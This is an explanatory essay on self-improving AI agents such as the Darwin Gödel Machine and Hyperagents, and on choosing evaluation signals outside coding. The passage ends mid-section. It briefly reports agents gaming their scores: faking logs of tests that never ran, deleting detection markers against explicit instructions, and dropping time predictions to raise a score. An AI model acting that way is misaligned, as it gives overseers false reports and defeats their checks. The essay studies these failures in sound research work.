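# Self-improving AI agents on tasks other than coding, and the choice of the signal they optimise

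## How a self-improvement loop works, and why coding came first

A self-improving AI agent is a program that helps redesign itself. Most today consist of a large language model and ordinary software that lets the model read files, run commands and work on a task in many steps. In a self-improvement loop, the agent or a program built around it repeatedly changes the agent, measures the result, and keeps or drops the change.

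The idea is far older than language models. I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s about machines that design more capable successors, and in 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. In practice, nobody can prove this for most changes to real software, so the recent systems try the change and check the score instead.

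Self-improvement loops worked first for programming. Whether they can also work for reviewing papers, grading proofs or serving customers depends on why they worked there, and explaining that requires looking at how the loops work.

### One turn of the loop

Each turn of the loop starts from a parent, an existing version of the agent. A proposer, usually also a language-model agent, suggests a change to the parent, such as a new tool or a different instruction to the model. The proposer is called the meta agent, and the part that does the scored work is called the task agent; one program can play both roles. The changed version, or child, runs on a set of tasks, and an evaluator (a test suite, a simulator, a person or another model) gives the results a numerical score. A rule called the gate then accepts or rejects the change. The simplest gate keeps the child if it beats the parent and deletes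 it otherwise. Other loops store many earlier versions in an archive and can choose any of them as the next parent.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ). θ is the language model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Σ is the scaffold, which consists of the prompts, the memory carried from one step to the next, the tools, and the control logic that decides when to call the model and what to do with its answer. Changing θ means training the model, while Σ can be changed by editing text files. Most loops called self-improving change only Σ.

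The model therefore usually stays frozen. So does the evaluator, because an agent that could edit it could raise its own score that way. People normally write the selection rule by hand and leave it unchanged. The term "self-improving" overstates the agent's role, since the model, evaluator and selection rule all come from outside, but the parts that remain editable matter a good deal.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

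The best-known case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It starts with a deliberately simple coding agent that has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and editing files, but only whole files at a time.

The system picks parents from its archive by lottery. An agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and already has n working children gets the weight

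1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. The left-hand factor favours high scores and the right-hand one favours agents that the search has not yet explored much. An untried agent at 50% has a weight of 0.5, against about 0.047 for an untried agent at 20%, so it is roughly ten times as likely to be the next parent. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, though, its weight has fallen to 0.05 and the two are almost level.

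Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, and the test results. It picks one general improvement and writes it up as if it were a feature request from a user. The parent then implements the request in its own codebase, and the result is the child. Because o1 also sees the benchmark's private tests, the answers could leak into the child's code. The researchers read through logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

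Scoring happens in stages to save money. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, each child first gets 10 tasks, mostly to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it gets 50 more. Children that solve over 40% of those 60 tasks and rank in the archive's top two are tested on a total of 200. Any child that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores below its parent. The only penalty for a low score is a smaller chance of becoming a parent later.

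After 80 rounds the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that had guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark figure is the better measure of improvement because it includes tasks the search had not selected on. The gain there was nearly a third smaller, which is about what one should expect after picking the best of many noisy scores.

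The improvements were ordinary ones that a human engineer would recognise as sensible. The agent acquired a way to view a file by line range and to replace a single string instead of overwriting the file. It also began to make several attempts at a task, have a model choose among them, and take earlier failed attempts into account. Progress was not steady. On SWE-bench, the final agent's ancestors include two, from rounds 4 and 56, that did worse than their parents but led to better agents.

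To find out which parts of the design mattered, the researchers removed them in turn.

| Variant | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always branches from the current best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, one bad change handicaps everything after it, and the loop gained nothing on Polyglot. Always branching from the best agent, as the earlier Self-Improving Coding Agent does, scores about ten points lower on SWE-bench. The row in which the starting agent makes all the changes tests the value of *self*-improvement. The task agents still evolve there, but the agent that rewrites them never improves, and progress tapers off early. Three full runs on Polyglot had a standard deviation of 2.3 points,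 so a ten-point gap is probably not luck, though three runs is a small sample.

It is less clear than the paper suggests how far the gains carry over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during the search, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, an impressive gain over the starting agent's 19.0%. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against 35.6% for the starting agent, and 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against 32.0%. The researchers also count these results as evidence of generality, but gains of just over one point are weak support for it.

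Papers on later coding loops report much higher scores. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports a rise from 50.8% to 93.2% on a 60-task subset of Polyglot, where a rival method, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, reached 77.9% from the same start. These figures can't be compared directly with the DGM's because the underlying model and the task subset both differ, and the starting agent already scored well above the DGM's final result. Still, little doubt remains that such loops raise coding scores.

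### Autoresearch, and loops that improve something else

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released *autoresearch*, a much smaller loop built around three files (Karpathy, 2026). The first prepares the data and contains the evaluation code, and it stays fixed during a run. The second holds instructions in plain English, which the human edits. The third, `train.py`, defines a small language model and its training procedure, and is the only file the agent may change.

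The agent edits `train.py`, trains the model for five minutes, and checks the validation bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text it did not train on. It is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte, so lower is better. If the number falls, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise, it restores the old file. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. The fixed time limit makes very different edits comparable, because a bigger network has to improve the score within the same five minutes. It also makes the results depend on the hardware, so the best recipe on one graphics card may not be the best on another.

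Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that in one two-day run the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Applied together to a somewhat larger model, these changes cut training time by 11%. More than 97% of the experiments produced no improvement, which is tolerable when each takes five minutes but would not be if each took five weeks.

The agent in autoresearch is a commercial coding assistant that tunes a different, much weaker model. The assistant itself does not improve during the run, though autoresearch often comes up in discussions of self-improving AI. The test that separates this kind of loop from a self-improving one is whether one round's output helps produce the next round's proposal. In the DGM it does, because each accepted change alters the program that will write later changes. In autoresearch, the improved script is only the starting point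 for the next edit. A later project in the same style, *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), also improved a product rather than the agents, in this case three training recipes, and also kept the measurement outside the agents' control.

Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search over model designs that large laboratories had run for years. He replied that those methods were far weaker because they had no language model that could write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. Both points seem fair, since the loop is old but language models make better proposals than the earlier methods did.

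His broader claim was that agents can work on "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". The condition "you care about" matters because a loop's signal can differ from its goal. The goal is what the people running the loop want, whether or not anyone can measure it. The signal is the number used to decide which changes to keep. Often the signal only partly matches the goal it stands in for, which makes it a proxy. Karpathy's goal was a better way to train language models, and his signal was the loss of a tiny model after five minutes of training. The 11% gain on a larger model is some evidence that this proxy was decent, at least for that modest increase in size.

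Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a worse problem, in which some of the DGM's agents wrote fake logs of tests that had never run. The team created a score for this fault, based on special markers in the agent's output, and set the loop to optimise it. Some versions fixed the problem, but another got a perfect score by deleting the markers, against explicit instructions.

### What programming has that other tasks may lack

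Code has two advantages for a loop of this kind, and it is easy to run them together.

One reason coding came first is that code is cheap to score. Many problems are far easier to check than to solve. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the examples of sudoku and the code behind a large website, which takes years to write but little time to check. A test suite automates this kind of check and turns the result into a number. Evaluation can still be expensive. Evaluating one DGM agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, and the full run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks. Sixty Polyglot tasks cost about $5 with a smaller model. The cost grows with the number of candidates multiplied by the number of tasks, so testing 80 candidates on 60 tasks each produces 4,800 pieces of work to mark. Software can mark that many, but a panel of poetry editors could not, at least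 not at a price anyone would pay.

The score is also mostly objective, because two people who run the same tests on the same program will generally get the same result. But it does not cover everything people might want from software. The technology writer Ramez Naam lists parts of software development as highly verifiable, alongside chess and formal mathematics, but he counts understanding what people want as one of the less clear-cut parts.

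Ren and colleagues have shown that a coding loop can work without a task score, at least in one setting. In their system, ELITE, a model proposes several changes to the same parent, builds each one, reads the resulting code, and combines the mechanisms that seem compatible. No candidate attempts a benchmark task until the search is over. The agent still improved from 60.0% to 85.6% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, against 86.7% for the DGM, a gap of less than one task. ELITE does still reject versions that fail to compile or run, and performance collapsed when the researchers removed that filter. The model could probably choose well by reading code because designing a coding agent is itself a programming problem, and it has learned a great deal about programming. It may not be able to pick out a better poetry agent in the same way.

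The other advantage of coding is that the agent is tested on the same skill it uses to rewrite itself. Its own source is a codebase like any other, so if it gets better at fixing bugs in other people's projects, it ought to get better at modifying itself, and those gains can lead to more. The DGM paper calls this a key assumption. Some of its results fit the assumption. Of the agents that the full system generated, 51.3% could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the unimproved starting agent made every change. But the figure was also 32.5% for the variant without an archive, so better rewriting skill can't be the whole explanation.

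Even in coding, an agent's benchmark score can diverge from its potential for further improvement, as the work on the Huxley-Gödel Machine found, according to the survey in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). That system therefore rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. The DGM also has a step that does not improve with the agent. The evolving agent writes the code for each change, but another model, given a fixed prompt, decides what the change should be.

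*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses poetry to show what happens outside coding. When a loop is meant to improve an agent that writes poems, no test suite can check whether a poem is good. The loop can use ratings from readers, which are slow and expensive to collect, ratings from a language model, which are quick but may reflect poor judgement of poetry, or a count of something like rhymes. Each of these is a proxy for quality, so the score may rise without the poems getting better.

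Even if a perfect critic could score sonnets instantly and for free, and everyone accepted its scores, a self-improving sonnet writer would have a difficulty that the DGM did not have. The agent improves by editing its own Python code, and learning to write better sonnets doesn't make it better at that, so it would be no better at making its twentieth rewrite than its first. The underlying model can still write code, so the agent could keep finding improvements for a while. But those improvements wouldn't compound, and its gains would probably level off early, as the DGM's did when the starting agent made all the changes.

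Either problem can occur without the other. A chess program gets an exact result from every game, but playing better chess does not help it rewrite itself. Learning to write code that other people find easy to maintain should help an agent improve its own source code, but no quick test measures maintainability.

Fixing a bad signal requires a better evaluator, or at least a way to notice when the score no longer reflects the goal. When the task and the rewriting require different skills, a system can leave the rewriting to a separate, competent programmer or make the rewriting procedure itself modifiable, as Hyperagents does. A better rewriter doesn't fix a bad signal. If the poetry score rewards rhymes, for example, a more capable meta agent will just make the agent produce rhymes sooner.

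## Does the loop carry over to other tasks?

The poetry example comes from the fullest test so far of a self-improvement loop outside programming. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the Darwin Gödel Machine so that it could also improve the part of itself that makes the improvements. They tested it on three tasks besides coding: predicting which papers a conference will accept, writing reward functions for a simulated robot, and grading proofs from mathematical olympiads. Scores rose on all three. Some of the rise came from agents learning to give their answers in the right format, and a person could have achieved much of the rest by rewriting one prompt. These explanations don't account as well for the results of one experiment, which moved the improvers to a task that was new to them.

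### Putting the improver inside the program

The original DGM can't be used on a new task without modification. A separate model chooses each change to the agent, working from a prompt about improving the agent's coding ability, and advice about coding won't make a paper reviewer better at reviewing. The prompt is also outside the code that the agent may edit, so the loop can't fix it.

A hyperagent is a single Python program that contains both the task agent and the meta agent. The meta agent can edit all of it, including its own code. For example, it could add a routine that lists the most common mistakes in old evaluation results. Its descendants inherit that routine and can use it to choose their next change. The loop can therefore get better at rewriting even when getting better at the task doesn't help with rewriting.

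The starting version is deliberately simple. Its task agent sends each task to a language model in a single call and returns the response. Its meta agent has one tool for running shell commands and another for editing files. It receives the locations of the code and earlier evaluation results, along with the number of rounds left. Its only instruction is one sentence telling it to modify any part of the codebase, with no hint of what to fix or suggestion to read the results first.

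### What happens in a run

A round in Hyperagents runs as in the DGM, except that the parent's own meta agent decides what to change as well as writing the change. The formula for choosing parents is also the same, except that it compares an agent's score with the average score of the three best agents so far instead of a fixed 0.5. This matters when scores are high. With the fixed 0.5, untried agents at 80% and 90% get weights of 0.95 and 0.98, so the better one is only slightly more likely to be chosen. With the Hyperagents formula, if the top three average 90%, the weights are 0.27 and 0.50.

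One program had to do both paper review and robot reward design in the same run. The formula used the average of its two scores, and the meta agent could read the results for both tasks.

As in the DGM, each new agent first attempts a small sample of the training tasks. In paper review, it gets 10 of the 100 training papers and continues to the rest if it judges at least one correctly. In the robot task, it writes three reward functions, and three more if any of them scores above zero. These low thresholds exclude broken agents but keep weak ones. When one run covers both tasks, an agent that fails either sample gets no further tests on either task, and everything it has not attempted counts as zero.

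Paper review has another 100 validation papers, and an agent's score on those determines its chance of becoming a parent. The meta agent can study the training results in detail, so an agent might do well on the training papers only because its rules fit those particular papers. The robot task has no validation set and uses the training score instead. The held-out test is another 100 papers and a different robot task, which the researchers use only at the end, on the agent that did best in the search.

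The meta agent may rewrite prompts, tools, memory, error handling and control flow. It may also change how often the program calls a language model, within a time limit for each round. Two systems that run for the same number of rounds may therefore use different amounts of computation. The language model, the evaluator, the task data, the number of rounds and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed.

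In a side experiment, the researchers let the meta agent rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from a purely random draw. In every run it soon arrived at versions of the upper confidence bound, a standard method that gives a bonus to options the search has rarely tried. With these rules, the average test score across paper review and the robot task was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the hand-written formula. None of these differences is statistically significant, and they give no reason to replace the formula.

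Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the changes in the non-coding experiments, and the older GPT-4o read the papers. A shared run of 100 rounds used about 84 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), with 33 million for writing changes and the rest for evaluation.

### Reviewing papers and rewarding a robot

In the paper-review task, the agent reads the full text of a submission to ICLR or NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences, and answers "accept" or "reject". Its score is the share of answers that match the conference's decision. The published system for comparison is the AI reviewer from AI Scientist-v2, a program that writes research papers and uses the reviewer to improve them.

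In the robot task, the agent writes a reward function, a formula that scores a robot's behaviour from moment to moment. A standard training algorithm then adjusts the controller of a simulated four-legged robot to collect as much reward as possible, and the simulator measures how well the trained robot performs the task. During the search, the task is to walk forward at a given speed. On the held-out test, it is to raise the torso as high as possible. Rewarding height directly is the obvious solution, and it produces a robot that stands up straight and stays there. Jumping gets the torso higher, but the robot has to crouch first, which a reward for height alone discourages.

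The researchers ran each method five times for 100 rounds. The table gives the median test score, with its 95% interval in brackets.

| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
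| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Published reviewer / reward for height alone | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The intervals come from bootstrapping, which recomputes the median on many random resamples of the runs. With only five runs, such an interval is in effect the range from the worst run to the best. The original DGM, for example, had a median of zero on paper review, but at least one of its runs reached 0.510.

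The starting agent scored 0.0 on a yes-or-no question, where random guessing would get about half of the papers right, because its answers were not in the form that the scoring program expected. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute part of the early improvement to learning the interface. In their logs, one intermediate version accepted 99% of papers and had an accuracy of 49%. This suggests that an agent could get about 0.5 of the final 0.710 by giving every paper the same valid answer, so only the rise from roughly 0.5 to 0.7 is evidence of better reviewing.

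That is still a real gain, and it puts the median run eight papers out of 100 ahead of the published reviewer, although the worst run fell four short. Another doubt is that GPT-4o may have seen some of the conferences' published decisions in training, which the researchers did not control for.

The robot result looks smaller, but it is in some ways better evidence because the test task differs from the training task. A reward function that makes a robot walk does not make it jump, so the agent couldn't succeed by reusing its answer from training. All five Hyperagents runs beat the reward for height alone, though the worst run did so only narrowly, and the agents nearly always wrote rewards that produced jumping. The customised DGM often produced a robot that stood tall instead, and its median score of 0.348 equals that of the reward for height alone. However, both tasks use the same robot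 and simulator, and the code changes show that much of what the agents learned was how to write valid code for that simulator.

Two of the comparisons are ablations, in which the researchers removed one part of the system, as they had with the DGM. Without an archive, the median score on paper review stayed at zero. With a fixed meta agent, where the bare starting version writes every change, the median was also zero, and the best run reached only 0.130. The full system's advantage over each ablation is statistically significant on both tasks.

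The ablation with the fixed meta agent is weaker evidence for improving the improver than it looks, because the improver it holds fixed is extremely poor. In 100 attempts, a capable coding model with a one-sentence instruction never got a paper reviewer to answer reliably in the right format. Presumably it seldom looked at the evaluation results. The rule that failing one sample stops both tasks would have lowered its robot scores too, since an agent with no valid paper reviews could earn credit for at most three of its six reward functions. The ablation does establish that a bad improver gets much better when it can edit itself.

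The customised DGM is a fairer comparison. The researchers replaced its coding-specific prompt with one that contains a description of the task, a report of the results, the agent's log and the code of both agents, followed by a request for one general improvement. This prompt is fixed, though the agent that implements the improvement can still evolve. This small manual change raised the DGM's score from 0.0 to 0.590 on paper review and from 0.0 to 0.348 on the robot task. Hyperagents has the higher median on both, but neither difference is statistically significant.

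With so few runs, that finding doesn't show that the two systems are equally good. The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares results in pairs. If the pairs were the five runs, as seems likely, the test can reach the usual 5% threshold only when all five favour the same system. Hyperagents may well have a modest advantage that would take more runs to detect. For now, the safer reading is that the system, working automatically, does about as well as it would if a person rewrote the prompt for each new task.

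Making the system more general did little to reduce its gains on code. On the full Polyglot benchmark, Hyperagents rose from 0.084 to 0.267, about as much as the DGM did with the same settings. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports that the answers to these coding tasks could still be reached through the version history in the released Hyperagents code, though the models in the original experiments may not have exploited this.

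### What the agents changed

At first, the meta agent mostly tried to adjust the paper reviewer's attitude. In generation 39 it told the reviewer to be rigorous and critical and to reject by default. The results were erratic, and by generation 54 the meta agent had recorded a lesson: "for LLMs, use structured processes, not attitude instructions". It then split the review into two stages, in which the reviewer first looked for weaknesses using a checklist and then applied a rule, such as rejecting any paper with two or more significant weaknesses.

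In the robot task, the agent's main problem was that it kept using variables the simulator does not have, such as the torque in each joint, so its reward functions crashed. In generation 8 the meta agent added a list of the variables that do exist. Later generations added stricter warnings, code examples and typical sizes for each reward term. These additions help with any task in that simulator, but they are closer to supplying missing documentation than to becoming better at robotics.

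The meta agents also did things the researchers had not asked for. They built tools for their own work, including a tracker that compared scores across generations, a script that warned when one answer dominated the predictions, and a file of notes for later versions. Some also became more cautious as fewer rounds remained, making large changes early and small repairs late.

The notes file shows how the tools worked together. One entry recorded that generation 55 had 63% accuracy but was too harsh, accepting only 25% of papers, while generation 64 had 61% accuracy and accepted 53%. The next change overcorrected, and by generation 66 the reviewer was accepting 94% of papers and its accuracy had dropped to 52%. The meta agent traced this to phrases such as "critical yet fair", restored explicit grounds for rejection, and set a target of rejecting about 60% of papers. An agent without the notes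 would have had to work out from scratch which change had caused the problem.

Any competent engineer would read the results, keep notes and check for lopsided predictions, so these habits are plausibly useful in general. The researchers could also have written a fixed meta agent with a tracker, a notes file and an instruction to use both, and compared it with the self-editing version, but the study lacks this comparison. If the fixed version did just as well, the benefit would come from having a decent improver, whether or not it had edited itself.

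### Moving the improver to a new task

If the meta agents had learned something general about making improvements, it should help on a task they had never worked on. The researchers tested this on proof grading, which they had held out. Each item in the benchmark, IMO-GradingBench, contains an olympiad problem, a reference solution, marking guidelines and a candidate proof. The grader must give the proof 0 (incorrect), 1 (partial), 6 (almost correct) or 7 (correct) points. Its score is the share of proofs to which it gives the same grade as a human expert.

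They also needed a measure of how good a meta agent is at improving other agents, as opposed to how good its task agent happens to be. Their measure is improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent M starts with a task agent A and makes up to k new versions, working from A and its descendants. M itself stays frozen throughout, so the measure does not mix its skill at improving the task agent with its skill at improving itself. The researchers then pick the version with the best validation score, which may be A itself if nothing beats it, and compute

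imp@k = test score of the chosen version − test score of A

Choosing on validation tasks and measuring on test tasks keeps a lucky test result from deciding the choice. One weakness is that a rise from 0.0 to 0.1 counts the same as one from 0.7 to 0.8, which is usually much harder. The researchers say this does no harm when all the agents compared start from the same level.

From each of the five earlier runs on paper review and robot rewards, they selected one agent to transfer. They did not choose the highest scorer, because a good reviewer may be a poor improver. Instead they looked for the agent whose descendants had improved most on it, using the growth score

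G(i) = average over all descendants j of (αⱼ − αᵢ) × 0.6^d

where α is an agent's score and d is the number of generations between agent i and its descendant j. A child that scores 10 points higher than the agent contributes 6 points to the average, and a grandchild that scores 10 points higher contributes 3.6. The discount favours agents whose descendants improve quickly, since an ancestor deserves less credit for something that happened many generations later. Only agents with at least three descendants were eligible.

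After 50 rounds of grading proofs, the transferred hyperagents had a median imp@50 of 0.630. The researchers then undid the edits to one half of each hyperagent, which let them transfer an evolved meta agent with a fresh task agent, or an evolved task agent with a fresh meta agent.

| What they transferred | imp@50 in each run, sorted | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither half | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.00 |
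| Task agent only | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Both halves | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The transfer of the meta agent is the strongest result in the study. The worst run with a transferred meta agent gained 0.54 and the best run without any transfer gained 0.13, so the difference is clear without a significance test. The evolved task agents helped little, which makes sense because they were built to review papers and design rewards for robots. Almost all of what transferred was in the meta agent, the code that does the improving.

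The starting grader also scored 0.0 because it failed to produce valid output, so it is less clear what the meta agents could do with it. A large part of the 0.630 must have come from noticing and fixing that failure, and the rest from writing a reasonable marking prompt. ProofAutoGrader, a published grader with a human-written prompt, scores 0.670 on the same test. The evolved meta agents can therefore turn a broken grader into one almost as good as the published version in 50 rounds, while the one-sentence meta agent can't. That skill is useful and fairly general, but it is different from improving a grader that already works.

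The same test with agents from the customised DGM gave an imp@50 of 0.0. The researchers conclude that the DGM's earlier gains depended on customisation for each task. The comparison supports this, but the DGM here appears to have had no prompt adapted to grading, so the test doesn't show how well a DGM customised for grading proofs would have done. On the two earlier tasks, the customised DGM's results were close to those of Hyperagents.

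### Whether the gains compound

The researchers tested whether earlier gains make later ones easier by running the full loop on proof grading for 200 rounds, with the meta agents again free to edit themselves. Runs that started from transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640 (range 0.550 to 0.720), while runs that started from the bare agent reached 0.610 (range 0.510 to 0.680). The difference is not statistically significant.

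If the gains compounded, the lead should grow or at least last. The agents that started from scratch had nearly caught up by the end, so the inherited skill seems to have given a faster start without a clearly better final result. The 0.640 is also barely above the 0.630 that frozen meta agents had reached in a quarter of the rounds. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. Progress in their experiments levels off within a few hundred rounds, which they suggest may be due to the fixed tasks and scores. They do argue that gains near the top of the range are harder to make, which is true but applies equally to both sets of runs.

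In a further experiment, the researchers gave a working grader, ProofAutoGrader, to a transferred meta agent and ran the loop for another 200 rounds. The best resulting grader scored 0.700 on the test set, compared with 0.670 for the original, and accuracy on the whole benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601. The whole benchmark gives a steadier estimate because it is larger, but it includes the proofs that the search used for training and selection.

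The improvement came mainly from the middle grades. ProofAutoGrader tended to grade imperfect proofs as either fully correct or worthless. The new grader correctly identified 43 almost-correct proofs instead of 13, and 72 partial ones instead of 47, but it missed more of the fully correct proofs. Exact agreement with the human grades clearly improved, although the average distance from them hardly changed, falling from 0.178 to 0.175.

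Some of the new instructions also look tailored to the benchmark. At one stage the prompt gave the proportion of proofs to expect at each grade, including about 35% with full marks, and listed the most common mistakes from the last evaluation with a count for each. This advice helps when the next batch of proofs resembles the last one, but a teacher with an unusually strong or weak class would do better without it.

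### A rerun on reasoning puzzles

The Hyperagents team chose the tasks and built the rival systems in its own study, so results from other laboratories are valuable. In *Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement*, Wang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) ran Hyperagents with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, on two collections of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. After ten generations, Hyperagents solved 70% of 50 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and 60% of 50 from ARC-AGI-2. The loop evidently runs on abstract reasoning too, but the figures don't show how much it added to what the model could already do.

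The study's main subject was a rival method that never changes the agent. Identical agents each attempt a puzzle, post their findings to a shared forum, and argue over one another's claims. A model condenses the surviving claims into notes for the next generation of agents. This method solved 86.7% of the puzzles in one collection and 82.7% in the other, at less than half the cost on both. Hyperagents also trailed the original DGM on coding, scoring 52% against 58% on Polyglot and 42% against 54% on SWE-bench Pro.

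These are single runs of Hyperagents by researchers with a competing method, so the exact gaps deserve little weight. The notes also had an advantage they would not have on new problems, because each unsolved puzzle returned in the next generation and the agent then received advice based on earlier failures at that puzzle. On 20 unseen puzzles that the models had failed without help, Haiku's own frozen notes raised its success rate from 13.3% to 23.3%, a smaller but more relevant gain.

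Still, the result fits Hyperagents, where the meta agents created several tools for themselves, including a file of notes. Much of the benefit of a self-editing program may come from keeping careful records of what worked. If so, people could get that benefit without letting the program edit itself, and could more easily check what it had learned.

### The score still came from people

Hyperagents addresses the mismatch between the skill a task requires and the skill of rewriting an agent, one of the two obstacles to taking self-improvement beyond code. It shows that the loop can build a competent improver from almost nothing while working on tasks that involve no software repair. It also suggests that this obstacle is smaller than it first seemed, because a person could get past it on two tasks by rewriting a prompt, and in both systems most of the ability to edit code came from a frozen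 language model that was already good at it.

The other obstacle, the lack of a trustworthy score that is easy to obtain, remains. People had supplied a numerical evaluator for each of the three non-coding tasks. Conference committees had already decided on every paper, engineers had built a physics simulator and chosen what to measure in it, and mathematicians had graded the proofs by hand. The system only had to match these judgements or raise these measurements, and it could try thousands of times without further human input.

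Paper review is the case where the score is furthest from the goal. The agent outputs one word, and a correct rejection gets the same credit whether the agent found a fatal flaw in the paper or objected only to its formatting. The study did not test whether the evolved agents write useful reviews. If the committees favoured fashionable topics, an agent that learned to favour them too would score higher. No change to the editable part of the program could correct this, because the committees' past decisions define what counts as an improvement. The later Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators change during the search as well, but someone must still decide what makes one evaluator better than another.

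Conferences publish thousands of decisions in a form that a program can check. A company that wants its agent to give customers better answers usually has no such data, so it has to decide what to measure before the first round.

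## Choosing what to measure

The company can make most of this decision before it runs the agents, by writing down what it wants, listing measures that might approximate it, and testing each one on examples whose quality it already knows. Changing the signal later is disruptive, because old scores can't be compared with new ones and every agent in the archive descends from parents selected using the old signal.

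### From a goal to a list of signals

The written goal should include what the agent must keep doing as well as what it should improve. Listen Labs' *Autoresearch At Listen*, a company's account of its own product, shows what can happen otherwise. Listen Labs uses AI to conduct interviews and sells the analysis, and it has used loops like Karpathy's to improve several parts of its software. One part reports which emotions a speaker shows in a video, and when. People had labelled the emotions in a set of videos but not the times, so the score depended only on the emotions. The coding agent deleted the time predictions, and the score rose by a few percentage points. If someone had written the goal as "report which emotions appear and when", it would have been obvious that the score did not measure timing.

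The company describes four kinds of measurement, each needing more judgement than the last. The simplest is the time a database query takes. For emotion detection, the company can compare results with human labels. An assistant that answers clients' questions about their interviews has no reference answers, but the company can write criteria for each request. If a client wants a short clip of a woman who dislikes some feature of the product, the criteria are that the assistant returns a video, that it lasts under 30 seconds, and that the speaker is a woman who is unhappy with the product. A language model used as a judge marks each criterion as pass or fail. Long research reports don't suit pass-or-fail marking, so the judge compares the reports from two versions of the software and picks the better one.

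The article gives few numbers, and nobody outside the company has checked it. I would trust the failures it reports more than the successes, since a company has little reason to invent failures that make it look bad.

Signals for a customer-service agent might include whether the customer writes again about the same problem within a week, the customer's rating, agreement with what experienced staff wrote in similar cases, an AI judge's verdict, and how often the agent gives the same answer when asked the same question five times. All of these are proxies for the quality of the answer, and they go wrong in different ways.

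### Trying the signal on known cases

The obvious way to check a signal is to see whether it correctly ranks a few dozen past outputs whose quality people agree on. The set should include awkward cases, such as a polished answer that is wrong, a clumsy answer that is right, and a lazy output like a paper review that accepts everything. A fixed set of human labels or objective results used to check the evaluator, rather than the agent, is called an anchor.

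Listen Labs found that AI judges were bad at rating reports on a scale because they tended to give almost anything a good score. Choosing between two reports worked better, but the choice could depend on which report came first. The company therefore runs each comparison in both orders and records a tie if the order changes the winner. With the client assistant, it discovered only after several rounds that many of the failures the judge had reported were the judge's own mistakes. An anchor would probably have exposed this before the loop started. Correcting the judge raised the assistant's scores without any change to the assistant, so the company had to rescore the old version for a fair comparison.

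A signal can rank the extremes correctly and still fail to distinguish between the versions being compared. A university mathematics exam, for example, separates professors from first-year students but gives every ten-year-old zero. The paper-reviewing agent in Hyperagents also started at zero because it gave no valid answers. Partial credit for nearly valid answers might have helped the loop get above zero sooner.

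*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a related result for training a model's weights. If a scorer gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the model currently produces, the model learns slowly, even if the scorer ranks those outputs accurately. A more accurate scorer can therefore train a model more slowly, and the best scorer for one starting model may not be the best for another. The proof covers gradient-based training, not programs that edit their own code, but for these too it helps to check that the signal gives different scores to versions near the agent's current level, both before the loop starts and again once the agent has improved.

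### Noise, time and money

A gap between two versions means little until one knows how much the score moves when nothing has changed. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, compared these two quantities for 30 language-model benchmarks. Their measure is

signal-to-noise ratio = (largest gap between any two models / mean score) ÷ (standard deviation / mean score, for late copies of one model)

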